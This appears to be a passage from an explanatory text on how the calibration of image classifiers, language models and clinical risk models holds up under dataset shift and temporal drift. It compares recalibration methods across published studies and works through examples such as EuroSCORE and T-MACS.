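The CIFAR-10 tests compared an uncorrected network with six alternatives. Temperature scaling adjusted the network's confidence using a single number fitted to clean photographs. An ensemble averaged the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting weights. Dropout averaged the results of many passes through one network, with random parts switched off each time. Variational inference learned a range of plausible values for each weight and averaged the results over samples from those ranges.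 The last two alternatives were versions of dropout and variational inference that needed less computation and changed only the network's last layer.

Each method therefore has 80 ECEs per dataset. Here are their quartiles:

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
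| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Variational, last layer | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

In this benchmark, temperature scaling cut the median ECE on CIFAR-10 by more than half, even though the temperature was fitted on clean photographs. People sometimes cite the benchmark as proof that temperature scaling fails under shift, but that claim is too strong for these two datasets. Still, for a quarter of the corruptions, the ECE after temperature scaling was above 0.18, which a developer could not have predicted from the clean results.

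The ranking of the methods also depends on the size of the shift. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile (0.022 against 0.031) but a much higher one at the upper quartile (0.180 against 0.110). A developer who tested only mild corruptions could easily choose the method that is worse calibrated under severe ones.

Ensembles probably do well because their members disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose three networks each choose between eczema and psoriasis. On a familiar photograph, all three give eczema a probability of 0.9, and so does their average. On a blurred photograph, two give eczema 0.9 and the third gives it 0.1. The average falls to 0.63, although each network is as confident in its own answer as before. Averaging only helps in this way if the networks make different mistakes.

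Ovadia and colleagues tested whether ensembles do better simply because ten networks have more capacity than one. They doubled the number of filters in the uncorrected and dropout networks, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium and strong corruption. An ensemble of ten needs ten times the computation and storage of a single network, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

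### Advertising data and unknown bacteria

The results differed for a network that predicts whether someone will click on an advertisement. The data had 37 million examples, about a quarter of them clicks, and some of the features were categories. Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories with random ones at various rates to roughly imitate how categories appear and disappear over time. On this altered data, temperature scaling fitted to the unaltered data made calibration worse. The median ECE was 0.113 with scaling and 0.097 without, and ECE was also higher with scaling at the lower and upper quartiles.

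If a network is slightly underconfident on unaltered data, fitting a temperature to that data can worsen calibration on altered data. The fitted temperature is then below 1, which raises confidence everywhere, including on altered examples where the network is already overconfident. This is only one possible explanation.

The ensemble did not have the best ECE here either, with a median of 0.100, slightly worse than the uncorrected network's. Dropout had the lowest, at 0.085. Yet the ensemble had the best median Brier score, and its reliability term was better than the other methods' at most levels of alteration. ECE and the reliability term both measure calibration, so whether ensembles are better calibrated under shift depends somewhat on the metric.

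In another experiment, networks learned to sort DNA sequences into ten classes of bacteria. They were then tested on a mix that included sequences from 60 other classes, for which none of the ten answers was right. The best method was an ensemble that averaged ten networks, but fewer than 65% of its answers with confidence of 0.9 or more were right. That figure depends on how many sequences from unknown classes the test contains, but averaging clearly didn't solve the problem.

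### Natural shifts in eight tasks

A developer could fairly object that clinics don't receive photographs with Gaussian blur at strength five. The quartiles also give every corruption equal weight, however rare it is in practice, and because the labels never change, the corruptions don't test label shift or concept shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) similarly object that most studies of calibration under shift rely only on such corruptions, and they note that earlier research found results on artificial shifts don't always hold for real ones.

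Their reply was to train 420 models on eight tasks with shifts that mostly arose without a researcher's help. Four of the tasks are medical:

- Chest X-rays: training on one public collection and testing on another.
- Diabetic eye disease: training on one large collection and testing on two others, with different equipment and from different countries.
- Breast density: training on images from one mammography scanner and testing on other scanners and another image type.
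- Tissue slides: training on slides from three hospitals and testing on slides from two more, which stain tissue differently.

The other four use everyday images. Two test new subgroups within known categories, one tests wildlife photographs from new places, and one shifts from photographs to sketches, paintings and clip art. Several tasks change the frequency of the labels as well as the images, so they combine shifts that the corruption benchmark separates. Medical classifiers will be used with new scanners and in new hospitals, whereas the shift from photographs to sketches is perhaps no more natural than blur.

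Roschewitz and colleagues again found that ensembles help. Averaging three models improved calibration both on familiar data and under shift, whichever recalibration method they used. Starting from a foundation model, which has already been trained on a very large image collection, also improved calibration in both settings. They compared the same architecture with and without this earlier training and found that the benefit came from the training, not from model size. Among models trained from scratch, larger ones tended to be worse calibrated.

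For single models, the most effective change to recalibration was adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the recalibration data in a ratio of about one to ten. The researchers labelled each texture as equally likely to belong to every class, so the fitted correction had to lower confidence on textures. Calibration under shift improved on all eight tasks, including the medical ones, whose images look nothing like textures. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a recent method that was designed for shifted data and also uses unrelated images.

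Some developers prefer to reduce overconfidence during training. Label smoothing replaces a label's probability of 1 with a slightly lower value, and entropy regularisation penalises concentrated probabilities. Before recalibration, using both gave the best calibration under shift on most tasks and halved the ECE on two of them. After recalibration, no special training loss consistently beat the standard one, so a developer who can recalibrate doesn't seem to need a special loss.

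### The trade-off with in-distribution calibration

The textures had a drawback. On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that methods with a lower ECE under shift had a higher ECE on familiar data, sometimes much higher. This trade-off is hard to avoid for a simple algebraic reason.

Write *a* for accuracy and *c* for average confidence on familiar data. Suppose the shift lowers accuracy by *D* and average confidence by *d*. The model's overconfidence is then

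$$\text{familiar: } c - a \qquad\qquad \text{shifted: } (c - d) - (a - D) = (c - a) + (D - d)$$

The two differ by *D* − *d*, and the ECE is never smaller than the size of the average overconfidence, so

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{familiar}} + \text{ECE}_{\text{shifted}} \ge |D - d|$$

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% under shift but average confidence falls by only five points, the ECEs on familiar and shifted data must add up to at least 0.15. The ECE could be 0 on familiar data and 0.15 under shift, the reverse, or something in between. Recalibration that lowers all confidence by the same amount only moves error from the shifted data to the familiar data.

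When the correction is a single temperature, the textures mostly work in this way because they raise the temperature for every input, familiar or not. A higher temperature doesn't lower all confidence equally, so it can change *d* a little. To reduce both errors, confidence has to fall more on the inputs where accuracy falls, or accuracy has to fall less. Ensembles can do the first because their members disagree more about unfamiliar inputs. Foundation models may do both, since they improved both accuracy and calibration.

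The same reasoning helps explain why recalibrating each member of an ensemble before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while recalibrating the finished ensemble often gave better calibration on familiar data. Averaging lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, so an ensemble of calibrated members tends to be underconfident on familiar data, and its accuracy can fall somewhat before it becomes overconfident. The advice for a single model is wrong for an ensemble, because adding textures as well often made ensembles worse on both familiar and shifted data, presumably by lowering confidence too far.

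Whether the trade is worth making depends on the cases the model will be used on. If 80% of the clinic's patients resemble the test collection, raising their error by ten points to lower it by ten points for the other 20% makes the average error worse. The clinic might still accept the trade if the unfamiliar patients are the ones with dangerous conditions.

### Language models tested on other kinds of question

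A single language model answers questions about medicine, history and mathematics, so a correction fitted to one kind of question will regularly be applied to another. Three teams measured how this affects calibration in 2026. Each compared its own method with rival methods it had set up itself, so the comparisons between methods deserve more caution than those between familiar and shifted data. The models they tested were small by current standards, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters.

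**A temperature from the wrong data.** Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested four open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and general knowledge. They fitted corrections either to questions from the same collection or to Alpaca, a set of general instructions with written responses. Their own method, CALM, changes the model itself. It trains the model to answer correctly while adjusting temperature-like settings for each token so that the probabilities are less concentrated. The ECEs on the multiple-choice questions were:

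| Model | No correction | Temperature from same collection | Temperature from Alpaca | CALM from same collection | CALM from Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.175 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.086 | 0.088 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.253 | 0.082 |

The temperature columns isolate the effect of the fitting data because only one constant differs between them. (The paper gives the number of test questions as both 2,000 and 3,000, but each model's accuracy is identical in the two settings, which suggests one test set.) For Llama, fitting the temperature on matching data cut the ECE to an eighth of its original value, while fitting it on Alpaca raised the ECE by 40%. The Alpaca temperature also worsened Vicuna's calibration, achieved about a fifth of the possible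 gain for Mistral, and worked almost as well as the matching temperature for OLMo. The results on matching data were good for all four models, so nobody could have predicted these differences from them.

Alpaca is a severe test because its responses are free text, while the test answers are single letters. A temperature fitted on a different multiple-choice dataset might well have transferred better.

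CALM did better than the Alpaca temperature on three of the four models but worse than the matching temperature on all four. In CALM's best result, for Mistral, accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, which most users would not accept. Jin and colleagues warn that results for Llama and Mistral varied a lot between training runs. Strangely, both models were better calibrated after CALM trained on Alpaca than after it trained on the right kind of question. One run of each may be too few to explain this.

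They also trained models on PopQA and tested them on TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions, with free-text answers. Here, confidence was the share of sampled answers that had the same meaning. The average ECE was 0.067 with CALM and 0.085 with no correction. The three training methods compared with CALM averaged 0.102, 0.111 and 0.646, all worse than no correction.

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) recalibrate a model's confidence without knowing which answers are right. They have the model answer each question twice and record whether the answers agree. Then they fit a step function that converts a score, such as the model's token probability, into the chance of agreement, and use that chance as the confidence. In another version, they first train a new score on the model's internal state. Once fitted,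 both versions need only one answer per question.

They fitted the correction either to questions from the test's own dataset or to those from another dataset on the same subject. For maths, the datasets were GSM8K and PolyMath; for general questions, they were SciQ, TriviaQA and WebQuestions. These are the average ECEs:

| Confidence | Maths, same dataset | Maths, other dataset | General, same dataset | General, other dataset |
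|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Recalibrated token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, recalibrated | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 new answers | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The raw probability hardly changes between columns because it involves no fitting, so the extra error in the next two rows comes from using a correction on data it wasn't fitted to. On maths, the two corrections look equally good on the dataset they were fitted to. On the other dataset, recalibrated token probability is worse than the raw probability, while the learned score is slightly better. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. On general questions, both corrections lose part of their benefit but are still much better than no correction.

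They also fitted the correction to some of PolyMath's languages and tested it on others, for example fitting it to Romance languages and testing it on the rest. The average ECE was 0.135 for the raw probability, 0.081 after recalibration and 0.076 with the learned score. Changing the language therefore seems to harm calibration less than changing the maths dataset.

Asking the model for 100 new answers gave the lowest ECE under every shift, because this method measures agreement afresh for each question and carries nothing over from earlier data. But it takes about 100 times as much computation and, like the other two methods, is weakened by the fact that a model can be wrong in the same way every time.

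**Training on maths alone.** Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained models with reinforcement learning on maths problems and had them state their confidence twice. The confidence before reasoning earns a reward for matching the share of the model's attempts that succeed. The confidence after the answer earns a reward for matching whether that answer is right. As a check, they trained another version with the two targets swapped. They then tested the final confidence on new maths problems, on GPQA (hard science questions), and on TriviaQA and SimpleQA (factual questions). For the model with seven billion parameters, the ECEs were:

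| Training | Maths | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 0.211 | 0.609 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| CALIBER, targets swapped | 0.024 | 0.123 | 0.128 | 0.529 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.093 | 0.082 | 0.296 |
| *Accuracy with CALIBER* | *78%* | *38%* | *63%* | *5%* |

The ECE rose on every unfamiliar test, and it rose most where accuracy fell most. On SimpleQA only about one answer in twenty was right, so nearly all of the ECE there must be overconfidence. Average confidence on SimpleQA must have been about 0.35 with CALIBER and about 0.58 with the targets swapped. Both figures are lower than the average of close to 0.8 on maths, but still far too high for the models' accuracy on SimpleQA. In the terms used above, *D* was much larger than *d*.

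The larger, 30-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.022 on maths and 0.025 on GPQA, so calibration sometimes carries over almost completely. However, GPQA has only 198 questions, and the same model's ECE was 0.399 on SimpleQA. The maths figures are probably slightly too low, because Finlay and colleagues used the same maths questions to choose which stage of training to report.

### How well in-distribution calibration predicts calibration under shift

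Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on familiar data does not usually mean better calibration under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found that on several tasks, one improved as the other worsened. But they also found that foundation models and ensembles improved both, in which case a test on familiar data would be a fair guide to calibration under shift. The networks Ovadia and colleagues tested in 2019 are also older than the Vision Transformers that Minderer and colleagues found to be well calibrated, so their results may not be typical of later networks.

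The figures for CALIBER allow a more direct check, because they cover eight versions of each model: the starting point, training for right answers only, CALIBER, the swapped targets, and four other ways of training confidence. If the familiar test were a perfect guide, the versions would come in the same order on every test and the rank correlation would be 1. Their published ECEs give these rank correlations with the maths results:

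| Versions compared | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, all eight | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| 30B model, all eight | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| 7B model, six trained for confidence | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 30B model, six trained for confidence | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.31 |

Across all eight versions, the maths test looks like a good guide, in large part because the two versions with no training for confidence were the worst on every test. Among the other six, the correlations are mostly weaker. Six versions are too few for precise estimates, and a correlation of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Still, it makes sense that a familiar test can pick out a model with grossly inflated confidence but is much less useful for choosing between models that already do well on it.

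The findings conflict partly because the researchers varied different things. A temperature or a step function is fitted to the relation between score and accuracy on familiar data, and it helps on other data only as far as that relation still holds. The relation held fairly well for corrupted photographs and for OLMo, and badly for the advertising data and for Llama. Ensembling and earlier training on a large collection change how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs, so it is less surprising that their benefits carried over. This isn't a firm rule, since the ensemble had no advantage in ECE on the advertising data.

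Developers often use familiar data to decide which model to keep. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* that expected calibration error (ECE) on validation data reached its lowest point early in training and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. For one image classifier on CIFAR-10, the low point came at epoch 60 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Their method saves the early model and penalises later training for moving away from its probabilities. They choose the epoch using validation data, so a developer who wants good calibration on other data has to assume that the early model's uncertainty is also about right there.

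In CALIBER, the smaller model with swapped targets had a slightly better ECE and Brier score on maths than the standard version, and was 1.3 points more accurate. A developer who looked only at those three figures would have kept it, even though its ECE on SimpleQA was almost twice as high as the standard version's.

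## Change over time in risk models

Suppose the clinic avoids both of the earlier mistakes. A dermatologist diagnoses several hundred of its own patients, and the classifier's confidence matches the share of right answers at every level. Two years later, the nurse still relies on that result. Her reasoning has three premises:

1. On the day of the test, the classifier's confidence matched how often it was right.
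2. Nobody has changed the classifier since.
3. Patients, photographs and diagnoses are still related in the way they were on that day.

The second premise is true and easy to check, which probably makes the inference seem safer than it is. Calibration is agreement between a model's predicted risks and what actually happens, and leaving the model unchanged fixes only how it predicts risk. The conclusion depends on the third premise, which the clinic can't check without recent diagnoses.

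A test from last month is usually still good evidence, because not much changes in a month, but people keep citing tests long after that. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that every medical model has an expiration date, usually an unstated one, and that a single validation is only a snapshot. They would stop calling models "externally valid". That may be a little strict, since they grant that good recent results from dozens of hospitals would be reassuring, but a claim of calibration does need to include the date of the test.

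Most of the long-run evidence comes from hospital risk models, because hospitals have kept dated records of patients and outcomes for decades.

### Gradual, abrupt and seasonal change

Temporal shift can be a covariate, label or concept shift, or a mixture. Its timing determines how long a test result stays useful.

When conditions change gradually, for example because surgery improves or the population ages, a model's test results become less reliable as they get older. After an abrupt change, such as a laboratory switching to a different blood test, even the model's test results from the day before may be worthless. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists changing outcome rates, clinical practice and measurement accuracy among the causes of drift, and notes that the shift can be gradual or quick.

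A clinic that retests its model every year can still miss seasonal change. Suppose an infection affects 20% of patients in the colder half of the year and 10% in the warmer half. A model built on winter data predicts 20% all year, so it passes its test every January but is ten percentage points too high every July. A model built on the whole year's data predicts 15%, which matches the yearly average but is five points off in each half.

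The model can also cause drift if doctors act on its predictions and prevent some of the events. This makes drift harder to measure and correct.

### How a random split hides drift

Developers usually split their data into training and test sets at random. Suppose they have ten yearly cohorts of equal size, and the event rate falls by one percentage point a year, from 20% in year 1 to 11% in year 10. The patients' recorded characteristics stay the same, and the model has no input for the year.

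Each year makes up a tenth of both the training set and the test set. The model learns the average rate, 15.5%, which is also the average in the test set, so it appears calibrated. But its prediction is 4.5 points too low for year 1 and 4.5 points too high for year 10, and these errors cancel in the average. In year 11 the rate is 10%, so the prediction is 5.5 points too high.

A chronological split reveals the problem. The developers train on years 1 to 8, which average 16.5%, and test on years 9 and 10, which average 11.5%:

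| Training data | Test data | Predicted | Observed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of years 1–10 | The rest of years 1–10 | 15.5% | 15.5% | 0 |
| Years 1–8 | Years 9–10 | 16.5% | 11.5% | 5 |
| Years 1–10 | Year 11 | 15.5% | 10% | 5.5 |
| Years 8–10 | Year 11 | 12% | 10% | 2 |
| Year 10 | Year 11 | 11% | 10% | 1 |

If the rate falls by *r* points a year, a model trained on *n* years and tested on the next *m* years is too high by

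$$\text{gap} = r \times \frac{n + m}{2}$$

Using only recent data therefore shrinks the gap but never closes it while the trend continues. It also leaves fewer patients to learn from.

The random split is still useful because it shows whether the model has overfitted, meaning that it has learned accidents of the training data. The developers could also have found the drift in the same test set by comparing predicted and observed rates year by year. The mistake is to pool the years and treat the result as a forecast. A chronological split gives a better forecast, though it can also be wrong if the trend stops or something abrupt happens after the last test year.

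In *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Prediction Model for Illness Uncertainty*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a difference of this kind within six months. They used questionnaires from 966 cancer patients to identify those who felt very uncertain about their illness. A statistical test found no significant miscalibration on a random test set of 202 patients, but it did find some on a time-stratified set of 290. The AUROC was 0.724 on the random set and 0.663 on the time-stratified set. The contrast is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the two AUROCs have wide, overlapping intervals and a test on 202 patients can easily miss moderate miscalibration.

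### Calibration intercept and slope

Medical researchers often summarise calibration with two numbers, which describe the direction of the error in a way that the ECE can't. They take the predicted risk *p* for each patient, convert it to log-odds, and fit a line to what happened:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{event})}{1-P(\text{event})} = \alpha + \beta\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here α is the calibration intercept and β the calibration slope. Perfect calibration gives α = 0 and β = 1. If β is 1, a negative α means the model overestimates everyone's risk, and a positive α means it underestimates it. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%, and near 0% for patients whose real risk is 25%. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together.

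The intercept, α, measures the average error only when the slope is 1. Otherwise, it is just the true log-odds for patients with a predicted risk of 50%. Some researchers therefore estimate the intercept separately with the slope fixed at 1, but many papers don't make clear which version they report.

### Level drift and structural drift

Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, distinguish two ways a model can go out of date. In level drift, the baseline risk changes but the predictors keep their relative weights, so re-estimating the baseline is enough to repair the model. In structural drift, the weights change and have to be re-estimated.

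A model in use in Manchester makes the difference concrete. T-MACS estimates the chance that a patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, print its formula, which is roughly

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -4.766 + 0.089 \times \text{troponin} + \text{a fixed amount for each of six signs}$$

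Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Visible sweating, one of the six signs, adds 2.058 to the log-odds. A patient with a troponin reading of 20 and none of the signs has log-odds of −2.986, or a risk of 4.8%.

Suppose better prevention halves the odds of a heart attack for every kind of patient, a change called level drift. The hospital can correct every prediction by subtracting log 2, or 0.693, from the model's constant. A patient whose predicted risk was about 5% would then have a predicted risk of 2.5%.

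Now suppose instead that the laboratory adopts a test that reads twice as high for the same blood. The patient's reading becomes 40 and the predicted risk jumps to 23%, although the real risk is still 4.8%. Another patient, with an old reading of 5, goes from 1.3% to 2.0%, which could matter because T-MACS classes patients below 2% as very low risk and suitable for immediate discharge. Changing the constant can't correct both predictions. Lowering it enough to bring 23% down to 4.8% would leave the other patient at about 0.35%, roughly a quarter of the real risk. Halving all the log-odds and adjusting the constant would correct both predictions, but it would also halve the weight of sweating, which the new test doesn't affect, so the hospital has to halve only the weight of troponin.

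Liberski and colleagues treat a slope near 1 as a sign that the weights still hold, which is usually right, but the slope can also stay near 1 when weights move in opposite directions and the effects cancel out. For example, a model might have two equally common, unrelated signs that each add 1 to a baseline log-odds of −2, while the true weights have become 1.5 and 0.5. The model predicts a 27% risk for a patient with only one sign, but the real risk is 38% with the first sign and 18% with the second. Overall, 28% of these patients have the event, so the intercept, the slope and the reliability diagram all look fine. Checking each group separately would reveal the error.

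### EuroSCORE and the kidney-injury models

The best-known case of drift is EuroSCORE, which predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. According to *Cardiac surgery risk-stratification models*, its developers used 13,302 patients from eight European countries, with data collected between September and December 1995. Van Calster and colleagues summarise what happened when researchers later compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* gives similar figures for two age groups in a national series from 2002 to 2016:

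| Patients | Predicted, start → end | Observed, start → end | Predicted ÷ observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2001–2011 | 5.6% → 7.6% | 4.1% → 2.8% | 1.4 → 2.7 |
| Aged 70–79, 2002–2016 | 7.9% → 10.6% | 5.1% → 3.0% | 1.5 → 3.5 |
| Aged 80 or over, 2002–2016 | 14.2% → 15.0% | 8.9% → 4.4% | 1.6 → 3.4 |

The AUROC for all patients stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline, so anyone who tracked only discrimination would have thought the model was still working well.

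An outdated risk model can distort comparisons between hospitals. Suppose a hospital had average patients in 2011 and 5% of them died. That is far above the national rate of 2.8% but well below the 7.6% that EuroSCORE predicted, so a regulator using the model as a benchmark would have praised the hospital.

The mix of patients changed, but in the wrong direction to explain the result. Average age and the share of patients with a recent heart attack both rose, so EuroSCORE predicted more deaths, yet fewer patients died. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* attributes the overestimation to better care around surgery. Part of the rise in predicted risk could also come from better record-keeping, since Van Calster and colleagues note that using a model may improve the measurement of its inputs. If hospitals recorded old heart attacks more carefully, scores would rise without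 the patients being any sicker.

Drift may not explain all of the error, though. EuroSCORE was already 1.5 points too high in 2001. Its data were more than five years old by then, but they also came from different hospitals, and the British and Irish figures don't show how much of the error was due to time and how much to place. The gap widened after 2001, which is better evidence of drift.

*Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making* describes how EuroSCORE has been revised. The first official update, EuroSCORE II, came out in 2012, more than a decade after the original, with updated risk factors and better calibration. Researchers have recently developed EuroSCORE 3 to recalibrate the predictions for current patients.

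Machine learning models can become miscalibrated over time, as EuroSCORE, a simpler formula, did. Davis and colleagues built models of kidney injury acquired in hospital, using data from patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, and tracked the models' performance up to 2012 (Van Calster and colleagues also summarise this work). The models included logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. All of them kept an AUROC of about 0.75 but increasingly overestimated the risk.

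Over those years the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. A model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have overestimated the risk by about a quarter. The patients also became older, and more of them had a history of cancer or diabetes. More flexible algorithms didn't help, which isn't surprising, because all of them were trained only on data from 2003.

*Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems in use, also reports that calibration slopes and intercepts drifted substantially while the AUROC stayed acceptable for long periods. Missing inputs, delayed data and changes in which inputs were available tracked the loss of calibration more closely than patients' demographics did. A model can evidently go out of date because a hospital changes its software, even if its patients stay the same.

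### Three chronological tests from 2026

Recent studies cover fewer years than the EuroSCORE record, but they report more about what changed. Liberski and colleagues used 25,344 admissions to intensive care in the Polish region of Silesia between 2010 and 2020. They divided the admissions into five periods with equal numbers of patients. Four times, they fitted a model to predict death in intensive care using the earlier periods and tested it on the next one.

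Zhan, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients*, used data from 928 surgical patients at a hospital in Nanjing to build a model, setting aside 278 of them at random as a test set. They then tested the model on 152 patients from the following five months. Karaca, Çelik and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding*, studied infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining or valves. They fitted a model of death within 180 days to patients from 2008 to 2017 and tested it on patients from 2018 to 2026.

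| Study | Later patients | With the event | AUROC | Slope (95% interval) | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberski and colleagues, last period | 5,069 | 2,054 | 0.80 | 0.99 to 1.19 across four tests | 44.4% | 40.5% |
| Zhan and colleagues | 152 | 77 | 0.88 | 0.58 (0.45 to 0.79) | – | 50.7% |
| Karaca and colleagues | 123 | 41 | 0.73 | 1.03 (0.71 to 1.34) | 27.3% | 34.7% |

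The thirst model shows most clearly what a random split can miss. On the random test set, its slope was 1.05 and its intercept −0.03, both close to ideal. On the later patients, the slope was 0.58 and the intercept −1.23, yet the AUROC fell only from 0.91 to 0.88. If the slope and intercept come from the equation above, a predicted risk of 90% meant a real risk of about 51%, and a predicted 50% meant about 23%. At a cutoff of 50%, the model wrongly flagged 32 of the 75 patients who didn't develop troublesome thirst. Zhan and colleagues conclude that clinicians shouldn't use the model's individual probabilities until it has been recalibrated and tested again on new patients.

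### Drift or a different mix of patients

Some of this apparent change over time may arise simply because the later group includes different kinds of patients or comes from different hospitals. As with the clinic's close-ups and snapshots, a new mix does harm only if the model was already wrong for some groups or something unrecorded has changed.

Zhan and colleagues judged their patient mix generally stable over time because the later patients did not differ significantly from the earlier ones in the rate of thirst or in any of the model's six inputs. Their own counts make that doubtful. The model flagged 152 of the 278 patients in the random test set (55%), but 106 of the 152 later patients (70%). A fixed model's outputs can only differ if its inputs do, and the 15-point gap is about three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The inputs may have occurred in different combinations,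 which comparing one input at a time wouldn't reveal.

The change could also be seasonal. The later patients all had surgery between April and August, while the original data ran from January 2023 to March 2024, covering two winters and one summer. Five months of later data aren't enough to tell a lasting change from a seasonal one.

Liberski and colleagues tested how the link between each of 48 characteristics and death had changed in the Silesian registry. The unadjusted link changed significantly for 22 of them, but the number of units sending data had also fallen, from 29 in the first period to 15 in the last. When they adjusted for which unit each patient came from, the change remained significant for 12. Only six changed significantly both after that adjustment and after a separate one for the patients' other recorded characteristics. For cancer, the odds ratio for death, which compares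 the odds of death with and without the disease, fell from 0.96 to 0.46, as one would expect if cancer treatment had improved. But the region's cancer unit had also increased its share of admissions, and the change was no longer significant after the adjustment for units.

The model as a whole was more stable than its parts. Its AUROC on unseen periods was between 0.75 and 0.80, and Liberski and colleagues conclude that only the level drifted. In the last period, its predicted mortality was about four percentage points too high, which a new baseline would correct. This seems right as a summary, but the calibration slope was 1.19, so a predicted risk of 80% corresponds to an actual risk of about 84%, and a predicted 20% to about 16%. For patients with such high or low predicted risks, that error is as large as the level drift.

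It is less clear why the level fell. Mortality didn't decline steadily. It was 44%, 43%, 44% and 45% in the first four periods, then 41% in the last. That drop could reflect better care or the departure of units with higher mortality. It also depends on 756 patients in the last period whose outcome code nobody could confirm. Liberski and colleagues counted them as survivors, which is reasonable because other fields record them as discharged in good condition. The four-point drop would disappear if about 200 of them had died.

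Drift can make a model's predictions wrong whatever its cause, but what the model's user should do next depends on the cause. If the gap in Silesia comes from units leaving the registry, a unit that stayed might make its own predictions worse by adopting the new baseline.

### Drift or a small sample

Two studies report the gap between average predicted and observed risk. The endocarditis model has the larger gap, at 7.5 points, but the weaker evidence of drift. Karaca and colleagues give a 95% interval of −2.4 to +18.8 points for that gap, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight overestimate of risk to a large underestimate.

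The difference in sample size explains this. The endocarditis sample had 123 patients and an observed risk of about 35%, so the standard error of the observed rate was 4.3 points, compared with 0.7 points in the last Silesian period. The smaller Silesian gap is therefore more than five standard errors, while the larger endocarditis gap is less than two, even before accounting for the uncertainty in the original endocarditis model, which was based on only 47 deaths.

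Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group. The endocarditis test had 41 and the thirst test had 75. At a risk of 35%, a clinic would need about 360 patients for a gap of five percentage points to equal two standard errors, and more to have a good chance of detecting it.

The study can't settle whether the endocarditis model has drifted. The later patients had slightly lower predicted risk than the earlier ones but higher mortality, as would be expected if baseline risk had risen. In an analysis that allowed for predicted risk, the hazard of death was 1.47 times as high in the later years, but the interval of 0.97 to 2.24 includes no change. A hospital that raised every prediction to close the gap might therefore be correcting for chance, though leaving the model alone could mean underestimating patients'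 risk.

The small-sample objection has much less force against EuroSCORE, where the gap grew over 317,292 operations.

### Recalibrating or retraining

Once a hospital or company has found drift, it can recalibrate the old model or retrain it on new data. Recalibration with an intercept and a slope requires estimating only two numbers, while retraining estimates every weight again. Retraining can therefore repair structural drift, but it needs more data. According to work on transfer learning for clinical models, a full refit on recent data alone risks overfitting, because the new sample is often smaller and the old data are left unused.

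Reynard and colleagues published a plan, without results, to compare several options for T-MACS: leaving it unchanged, recalibrating it, adding new inputs, and updating it continually with less weight on earlier patients. They estimate that they need data on at least 170 heart attacks to fit the versions with extra inputs. Since 6.9% of their first patients had heart attacks, they would need about 2,460 people with chest pain.

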